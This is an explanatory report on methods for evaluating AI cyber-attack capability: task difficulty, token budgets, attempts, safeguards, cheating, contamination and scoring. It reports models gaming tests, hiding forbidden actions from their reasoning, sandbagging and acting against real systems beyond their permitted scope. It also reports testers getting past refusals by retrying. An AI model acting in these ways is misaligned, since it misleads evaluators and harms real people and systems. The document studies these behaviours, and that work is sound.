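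The difficulty of a task is hard to establish. Irregular predicts it before any model attempts the task, using factors such as how thoroughly people have already examined the software and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. In Irregular's later results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, but no Elite ones. Its success rate would have fallen from Easy to Hard if the bands had matched how difficult the challenges were for that model. GPT-6 Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular acknowledges that its predictions can be wrong and recommends judging capability across the whole suite. A claim that a model has "reached Hard" would therefore be weak evidence of its capability by itself.

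The suite also changes as Irregular adds challenges and companies patch their products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. In the later assessment, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Irregular therefore allows comparisons only between models tested on the same version of the suite at the same time. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, which is two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the same version but almost four times its rate in the older report.

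Even a real product may not have all its usual defences during a test. When GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers. A complete attack would also have had to bypass that layer.

### Weighing the choices

When designers plant an attack route in a test, they know the task is possible and can define its steps in advance. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a product page from the security company that helped build AISI's ranges, advertises "known completion paths". A model that fails such a test has missed something that was there to find, whereas failure on a real system is harder to interpret because there may have been no practical way in.

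A planted route can make the target artificially easy, and a grader looking for it may ignore other good work. During Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, but the discovery didn't count towards its score because the flaw wasn't on their list. Planted routes are useful for tracking growth between models because they stay the same, but success without one is much better evidence that a model meets a threshold involving well-protected real systems.

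Making tasks public lets other researchers check the test, but solutions then spread online, where models may learn them. Zhang and colleagues made Cybench public partly because other researchers couldn't run the private tests that AISI and OpenAI were using. Lee and Brumley went further and published their code and the full records of the public models' attempts. Private tests such as Irregular's reduce the risk that models have learned the solutions, but outsiders have to trust the company's descriptions. Details such as the number of tasks at each of AISI's levels at least help readers judge how strong a conclusion a private score can support.

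Short tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, but it succeeded little more than a quarter of the time on the company's longer scenarios. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives the near-perfect scores on short tasks as a reason for moving to scenarios.

When a test has only a few long tasks, an odd feature of one network can have a large effect on the result. This is why AISI treats its comparison of open and closed models on ranges as weaker evidence than the one on its narrow suite. Running the same range more often doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the result for that network more precise. Short and long tasks are most useful together. If a model improves on short tasks but not on long ones, it has probably gained individual skills without getting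 better at combining them.

### Are the ranges too easy?

A common objection to cyber ranges is that real networks have people and software watching for intruders. An attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access or have to start again. In The Last Ones, a model can try one noisy method after another and lose nothing but the tokens it uses, so its success rate may greatly overstate what it could do against a well-defended company.

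Evaluators have long accepted this point. In February 2025 Ghanem said he would probably want to check a model's ability to avoid detection first. Seventeen months later, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, although it had recognised that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

One response is to test evasion separately. Irregular has a set of short challenges in which models try to avoid detection by security tools. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56% on these, compared with 98% on simulated network attacks. The gap supports the objection, although the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The evasion challenges also can't show whether a model would stay hidden throughout a long attack.

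Liu and colleagues built defences into some of their ranges, including antivirus software, machines that restart periodically and cut off the intruder, and an AI defender that reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. The models adapted to some of these defences, for example by changing a malicious file after the antivirus software had removed it. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoys meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the system logs. An attentive security team might have stopped many of these attacks early. The defended ranges also differ from the others in layout and size, so comparing their scores can't show how much the defences alone reduced success.

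Other tests add live opponents or real defences. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes contests in which a model must defend its own systems while attacking its opponents'. FrontierCyber keeps many of the protections built into real products, but Irregular describes penalties for triggering alerts as a possible future addition. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own cloud platform, and found a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that models can find weaknesses in a defended system, but staff ran the exercise once, to help fix the platform, and it produced no score to compare with later models. AISI's newer Zero Energy range, which has stronger security controls, is a more repeatable test.

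The objection most weakens claims about what a model could do to a real company. It is less of a problem for comparisons between models on the same range, because they all had the same advantages. But a ranking from an undefended range might not hold on a defended one, where a slower, quieter model could get further than a faster one that sets off alarms.

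## Setting the budget and the test conditions

After choosing the tasks, testers have to decide how long a model may work on each one, what software surrounds it, how many times it may try and whether its safeguards stay on. Each of these choices can change the same model's score.

### Why one model can have several scores

AISI's token budgets count every token an agent reads or writes, and the agent rereads much of its earlier work at each turn (one action and the response to it). If it reread 100,000 tokens each turn, a budget of 2.5 million would last about 25 turns. Limits on turns, time or money can also end a run before the tokens run out.

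AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. A task that would take a skilled person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI had tested by then finished the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

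The scaffold determines whether a model can use a large budget. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit among the models AISI tested was 200,000 tokens. AISI's scaffold keeps runs within this limit by compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the earlier turns once the record of a run passes about 130,000 tokens. Without a similar method, a model couldn't use most of a 50-million-token budget.

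Testers can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would give a model ten attempts at a short puzzle, but each run would probably be too short to finish The Last Ones.

More attempts raise a score if one success is enough. A model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 59% on Irregular's ten long scenarios but succeeded at least once on nine of them. For ExploitBench, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead pools the flags that a model earns across five attempts at each flaw, so the score can be higher than that of any single attempt.

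Some testers tell the model when an answer is wrong and let it continue. AISI did this in its large-budget cyber tests but never ran them without feedback, so the effect of feedback on those results is unknown. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated answers raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. Feedback is less artificial in a cyber test than in an exam, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked.

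Safeguards can have an even larger effect. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also use separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block misuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cyber requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI offers through a special access tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed this test to measure refusals, so we can infer very little from the 1.5% about what Sol could do for someone who got past them.

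Testers who want to measure underlying ability switch safeguards off. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AISI disabled the classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July. AISI also gave the model internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. This made the test more realistic but riskier, and Sol used real online accounts and services outside the simulated network without permission.

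Tests with safeguards on, such as RAND's trial with human participants, show what ordinary users could get from a product. Whether safeguards are on matters little for some models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a joint study of how budgets affect cyber scores. Each ran some of its own private tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. They counted how many attempts had succeeded by each point in the token or turn budget.

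Larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly logarithmically with the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million helped about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a set of 71, the number AISI used in a later analysis.

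AISI and Irregular acknowledged that they made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. They also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds', although newer models gained more even with the same type of scaffold. The study is good evidence that tests with the usual budgets underestimated the ability of late-2025 models, but it is uncertain by how much.

AISI followed this in June with *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covers seven benchmarks and 12 models, the newest being Mythos Preview. Two of the benchmarks are cyber tests: a set of 71 CTFs and The Last Ones. AISI reused earlier results for both. The other five cover software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge.

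Extra tokens helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though AISI used only twelve of them. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added less than one point. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

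This fits the cyber results, where all ten models that attempted the CTFs were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The exceptions were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score.

A fixed budget can also understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones. On the CTFs, newer models nearly always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. They needed fewer tokens for tasks within their reach, which should have made a fixed budget limit them less, but they could also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. A low budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations, which affects estimates of how fast capability is growing.

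This pattern has to end when a model reaches the maximum score on a test. Mythos Preview got perfect results on the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite with no more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget could not have improved its results on those tasks.

Evidence from general benchmarks also suggests that extra tokens eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period, though later models could generally use more tokens before reaching it. Most of the analysis compares different models and doesn't follow one model as its budget grows. The results give reason to expect cyber scores to level off at some point, but they can't show where.

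### What a success costs

A low success rate can understate the risk if an attacker can afford to keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also measuring cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run. The cost per success was therefore about $224, which Irregular argues is manageable enough to consider the challenge practically solved.

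That is reasonable for criminals who attack many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular accepts that it is less reasonable for an attack on one closely watched system, where the first failure may alert the defenders. The estimate is also unreliable when successes are rare. On another challenge, the success rate was 4.16% and the cost per success was $965. That rate could come from one success in 24 runs, in which case a second success would have roughly halved the cost per success.

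AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget. Suppose that in ten invented runs, one succeeds after spending $4, three succeed after $8 each and one succeeds after $18. The other five would never succeed, however much they spent. Three possible spending limits would give these results:

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 of 10 | $49 | $49.00 |
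| $10 | 4 of 10 | $88 | $22.00 |
| $20 | 5 of 10 | $146 | $29.20 |

The lowest limit stops most of the promising runs too early, and the highest spends a lot on runs that won't succeed. AISI and Irregular saw cost per success fall and then rise in a similar way on their difficult challenges, and they recommend looking for the budget where it is lowest. In the example that budget is $10, which would miss the run that succeeds at $18. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a cost-conscious attacker might do, but testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability should set a higher limit.

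Cost per success also depends on prices, which change quickly, so Irregular recommends repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts as well. Token counts alone are not enough, because the same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. In AISI's July comparison of open and closed models, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about 70 times the estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

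If a model never solves a challenge, it has no cost per success, so testers should report how much they spent before giving up. A failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after $2.

### Comparing results over time

AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its narrow suite. Because the limit is fixed, a higher score can't come from a larger budget. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that the suite can't measure their time horizons. On its ranges, where it wants to see how far a model can get, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens.

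A high budget reveals more ability, but testers can't compare the new score with old ones unless they rerun the older models at the same budget. AISI's runs in the joint study cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 per model. Longer tests cost more, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials, it saved at least 57% of the planned runs, but the trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics and writing tests, not long cyber attacks.

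Testers can avoid much of the dilemma by setting a high limit and recording how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The score for any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point, as in the table of invented runs. Testers can plot these scores as a curve against the budget. A reader can use the score at 2.5 million tokens to compare a model with older ones, and the score at 50 million to get a better idea of its current ability. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if it knows its budget.

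The slope at the end of the curve helps show whether the budget was large enough. AISI divides the rise in score over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. It calls a gain below one percentage point weak growth. If a score rose from 60% to 62% over the last doubling, the gain would be about 6.6 points, and the 62% would be only a lower bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because turn limits, timeouts or a poor scaffold can also keep the score from rising.

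Curves can also show that a ranking depends on the budget. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model in AISI's comparison, but it later stalled. A test with a very small budget might have ranked it first.

The number of runs may change partway along a curve. On AISI's April chart of The Last Ones, the line for Claude Opus 4.5 averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. AISI marks the change with a dashed line. A bend at that point could come from the smaller sample.

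### What to look for before comparing two scores

Many publications leave out basic test conditions. AISI checked 61 sources, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, that reported results on its seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit, and 56% didn't give the number of runs per task. Some of the tests may not have had a time or turn limit, but readers can't tell.

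AISI's comparison of open and closed models reports its test conditions clearly. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten range runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI also checked the narrow-suite result with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, gives no token or turn limits.

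Before comparing two scores, a reader should look for these conditions in both reports:

| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or checkpoint, and the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts) |
| Tasks | The version of the test, the number of tasks and any hints |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether the token count includes what the model reads |
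| Scaffold | The tools available, any internet access and the method for handling long histories |
| Attempts | The number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average or needs only one success |
| Feedback | Whether the model learns that an answer is wrong and can try again |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how testers handled refusals |
| Scoring | What earned credit, and any changes since earlier reports |

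Even one developer's reports on the same benchmark may not be directly comparable. OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring and test infrastructure between its system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and these changes raised scores slightly.

Testers can still learn from a comparison under unequal conditions if the newer model had the disadvantage. If it scored higher with a smaller budget and everything else was the same, the budget can't explain its lead. If it had the larger budget, some or all of the lead may have come from the extra tokens, and testers would need to run both models under equal conditions to find out how much.

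## Checking that recorded successes are real

A cyber test score can be misleading even if testers run every model under the same conditions and add up the results correctly. The grading software usually checks only whether the right string or effect has appeared, so it records a success if a model copied the answer from a website, and a failure if the target machine crashed before the model could start. Testers have to look for these mistakes in the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did in each run, because the final percentage doesn't reveal them.

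### Models that break the rules

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often five models broke the rules of its cyber tests. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly forbid it. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. Calling it cheating doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone, and AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat.

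All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

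These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. Sol's 12.6% is therefore not the share of its recorded successes that were false.

AISI looked for the attempts using a monitor, another AI model that read each transcript and labelled any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Testing a monitor on known examples can't show how well it detects kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

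Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable alternative. When AISI did so, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said that the rules allowed it. Reading their reasoning also misses many cases. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. Testers therefore have to check what the model did, which is especially hard in a cyber test because the permitted actions are attacks too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions as suspicious.

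### How much cheating can change a score

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, searched its old transcripts for successful cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that it had affected at least 0.3% of CAISI's transcripts on Cybench. Only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had found flags or walkthroughs online and used them, so the effect on their scores was larger than the average across models.

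The share was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit publicly known flaws. Several models produced the effect the grader checked for, such as an unresponsive server, without using the intended flaw. They often did this on the same tasks, so a few badly designed tasks can distort many models' scores. *CVE-Bench v2.0* has since closed some loopholes, which lowered success rates.

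Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none guessed correctly. CAISI also used AI reviewers to search its transcripts, and found that they spotted unintended solutions more reliably when given the intended ones. Benchmark designers can help by giving testers the solutions, but if those solutions leak, future models may learn them.

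METR (2026) found a far larger effect when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was using software tasks, not cyber ones, to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task in human expert time that it completes half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

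| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Leaving such runs out avoids both problems, but here it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

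The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and a 24-fold increase would take about 21 months at that rate. The choice of counting rule could therefore make the same model appear to be on trend or far ahead of it.

METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was a sensible way to judge the risk. But because METR relied on the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result can't also be used to test whether the trend has changed.

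The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. METR thinks a task's prompts and exact wording can affect how often models cheat, so testers should make the rules clear and give all models the same instructions.

### Answers learned in training

A model can also pass a test without breaking the rules or solving the task. If the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data, it may repeat a memorized answer. This is called training-data contamination, and cutting off internet access during the test doesn't prevent it.

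One way to detect contamination is to compare agents' scores on old public tasks with their scores on new ones. *CTFusion* (2026) did this by entering AI agents in live competitions, whose tasks had not yet been released. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites the agents' scores as 14.4% on an older public set and 6.3% in the live competitions. Contamination could explain some of that gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a similar comparison, in which researchers identified 71 cases of memorisation. Removing them reduced the average success rate by 29%.

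*CTFusion* also gives examples of agents fetching public solutions during a test. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions. A human attacker would use the internet too, so not all of that gain was false, but a real target rarely has a published solution.

A transcript can help testers tell whether a model solved a task or recalled the answer. If the model submits a flag without taking the steps that would have revealed it, it probably remembered the flag or found it somewhere it shouldn't have. CAISI once discovered that agents had read a Cybench flag from a configuration file left within their reach. Testers can use statistics for a whole benchmark to spot signs of a problem, but they need the transcript to decide whether a particular success was genuine.

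Corrections for contamination can also change the apparent rate of progress. Irregular's chart of Cybench scores includes lower, corrected figures for some older models. If two models' true scores are 20% and 60%, and contamination adds 10 points to each, the reported scores are 30% and 70% and the 40-point gain is still correct. Correcting only the older score makes the gain appear to be 50 points. Readers should therefore check whether the newer scores on a chart have had the same scrutiny as the older ones.

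A benchmark can eventually become useless for tracking progress if models have trained on its contents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting results on this popular software benchmark because gains increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

### Failures that have little to do with ability

Refusals are usually the easiest false failures to spot, because the transcript shows the model declining the task. Testers who are measuring a model's underlying ability should retry the task or report the refusal separately.

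Broken tasks can be harder to recognise, since a task that no model solves may be impossible or just very difficult. They also put a hidden ceiling on the score. If 10 tasks in a set of 100 can't be solved, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that scores 81% has solved nine-tenths of the solvable tasks. As scores approach the ceiling, progress will seem to slow even if the models are still improving.

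An impossible task can also encourage cheating. AISI accidentally misconfigured one cyber task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested was so persistent in looking for a way around the problem that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Any success recorded on such a task would be false. Testers can catch many of these faults by running the intended solution themselves beforehand, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended.

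Testers sometimes can't run every task in a benchmark. Anthropic uses only 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks collected by Zhang and colleagues because of infrastructure constraints. Mythos Preview scored 100% on those 35, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%. Leaving out the other five is fairer than counting them as failures, but readers need to know that they were left out before comparing the result with one from all 40.

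### Models that hold back

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because high scores on them often do lead to such restrictions.

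Sandbagging is difficult to detect because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers can only measure it relative to the model's true ability, which they may not know. To get around this, the researchers gave a model harmless tasks with and without a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test, then compared its scores. If the model scores lower with the note, it is probably holding back. If the scores are the same, it may have tried its best both times or held back both times.

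The model in this experiment also had instructions to avoid being judged dangerous and to hide that it was doing so. A drop in its score would therefore show that a model can deliberately underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. For example, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. That alone doesn't show that the model held back. Recognising a test could even raise a model's score if it became more willing to attack something it thought was simulated. Irregular says that in most of the incidents it investigated, models took offensive action against real systems while believing they were in a simulation.

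Models might sandbag, which is one more reason to doubt that a low score means a model is below a threshold. If newer models sandbagged more than older ones, the trend in scores would also understate how fast capability was growing.

### Tighter controls after the 2026 incidents

Several cyber tests in 2026 affected real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one in July in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its permitted scope. At Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, some of which had internet access by mistake.

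Evaluators responded by tightening their controls. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October with live monitoring, changes to test design and stricter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI isolated its testing workloads from networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit what agents can access and to rehearse emergency shutdowns.

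These changes make it harder to compare scores from before and after the incidents. A model with restricted internet access has fewer chances to copy a solution, but it may also be unable to download a tool that a real attacker would use. If a live monitor blocks an action or stops a run, testers have to decide whether to count that run as a failure, and they should report their decision. A newer model could score lower than an older one only because the controls are tighter.

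## Scoring partial progress

After testers check which successes are real, they have to turn the runs into a score. Several scoring methods are common, and the same runs can look like steady progress under one and a breakthrough under another.

### Six scores and what they hide

| Score | How testers calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success rate | Runs that complete every stage, divided by all runs | How far the failed runs got |
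| Average steps completed | Steps completed in all runs, divided by the number of runs | Whether any run finished, and how much the runs differed |
| Best run | The most steps completed in any one run | How often the model gets that far |
| Milestones reached | The named points that a run, or the average of several runs, has passed | Progress between one milestone and the next |
| Solved at least once | Tasks with one or more successes in k attempts, divided by all tasks | How reliable the model is |
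| Average success per difficulty level | Successful attempts at tasks of one level, divided by all attempts at that level | Which tasks the model solved, and how consistently |

A percentage on a cyber range can mean the share of steps completed or the share of runs finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* scores The Last Ones by the share of its 32 steps that a model completes, so 50% means half the steps. In places the paper calls all 32 steps "milestones", although the range has only nine named milestones.

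A model's best run depends on how many runs it had. If a model finishes a range 10% of the time, it will finish at least once in 41% of five-run tests and 79% of fifteen-run tests. This matters for AISI's April chart of The Last Ones, where some models had ten runs at the full token budget and others only five. Best runs also can't distinguish between models that have all finished the range. The Decoder describes a later version of the chart in which two dashed lines for best attempts both reach step 32. The shaded bands on AISI's charts stretch from the worst run to the best, so they tend to widen as testers add runs and are not margins of error.

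The "solved at least once" score rises with the number of attempts too. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the effect on a whole benchmark's score depends on how p varies between tasks, which can't be worked out from the average. Suppose two models both average 50%, but one has a 50% chance on every task, while the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first model will solve almost every task at least once, and the second will still score 50%.

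GPT-6 Astra's 59% average on Irregular's ten long scenarios also combines different success rates. It solved nine of them at least once, so if all ten had the same number of attempts, it averaged about 66% on those nine and zero on the tenth.

A newer model can score lower on "solved at least once" while its average rises. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single-skill challenges at least once, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 in an earlier report. Yet Irregular found that Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. The two were almost level on avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Astra never failed in the first two areas, so both of its unsolved challenges must have been about avoiding detection. Sol may have solved those two by luck or because it had more attempts. Irregular may also have changed its setup,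 because Sol's averages differ slightly between the two reports.

Scores for each difficulty level are often more useful than one overall figure. Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, combines 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. But each level's score is still an average. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which could mean that it solved most of them every time or all of them most of the time. In those tests, AISI also allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, so a model's scores at the two ends of the scale are not directly comparable.

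### A larger average and a first finish

AISI's April results for The Last Ones look quite different depending on the score. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, 38% more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete the whole test, which it did in three of ten runs. That raised the best end-to-end success rate from zero to 30%, so models had crossed a threshold by that score.

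The two results are closely connected because a run that finishes also raises the average. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 comes from its three complete runs. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, and if the three had stopped there too, the lead would have been about two steps.

Although correct, the average of 22 steps doesn't describe a typical run. This is easy to forget because AISI draws its milestones as horizontal lines across a chart of average steps. If a milestone were at step 20, the line for Mythos Preview would end above it, even though a typical unfinished run would have stopped before step 20.

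The three completions are better evidence than the average of whether a model can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, and a single genuine completion would have been enough to show that it is possible. The average is more useful for tracking progress, especially before any model has finished.

Completion rates can also hide differences between models that do finish. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 later completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. These rates don't show which model got further in its seven failed attempts.

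### Why steps are not equal units

An average of 22 steps counts every step equally, but designers decide where one step ends and the next begins, and some steps are much harder than others. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score steps by difficulty. A test's designers rate how difficult each step would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10, before any model attempts it. They rate several skills separately, such as gathering information and avoiding detection, then combine the ratings into a score for the step.

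Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. Step 8 scores 3.4 and step 9 only 0.8. The scale is roughly exponential, so the gap is larger than it looks. To get a total for the whole exercise, Irregular uses this formula, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps and o is a separate score for planning and coordination:

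total = o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Step 8 contributes about 30 inside the logarithm and step 9 about 2.2, so step 8 has more than 13 times the weight of step 9. A simple step count gives each one point.

The formula also keeps the total from falling below the score of the hardest step. In the example the total is 5.4, which Irregular would class as medium difficulty, although no single step scores above 3.4. That total includes 0.84 for planning, which Irregular adds once for the whole exercise because it doesn't belong to any one step. Two exercises can reach the same total in very different ways, so Irregular also publishes the score for each step.

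These ratings are better than treating all steps as equal, but they still depend on the designers' judgment, even with detailed scoring guides and peer review. They also measure how hard each step is for people. Some steps that are hard for people are easy for models, so the ratings can't simply be used as weights for a model's score.

Even if every step were equally difficult, the order of the steps would still affect the score. Suppose a model always completes the first three steps of a ten-step task, passes step 4 in two runs out of ten, and always completes the rest once it passes step 4. It averages 4.4 steps. A new version passes step 4 in four runs out of ten and is otherwise identical. Its average rises to 5.8 and the share of runs that complete the task rises from 20% to 40%, although it improved at only one step. A model that never passed step 4 would average 3.0, however good it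 was at the six steps after it.

This also makes the later steps hard to measure. In the example, the first version's perfect record on steps 5 to 10 comes from only two runs, which may not have been typical. If the model got past step 4 because it had found something useful earlier, the same discovery may have helped it later. Its record on the last six steps would then overstate how well it would do from an average starting point.

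### What a stall can mean

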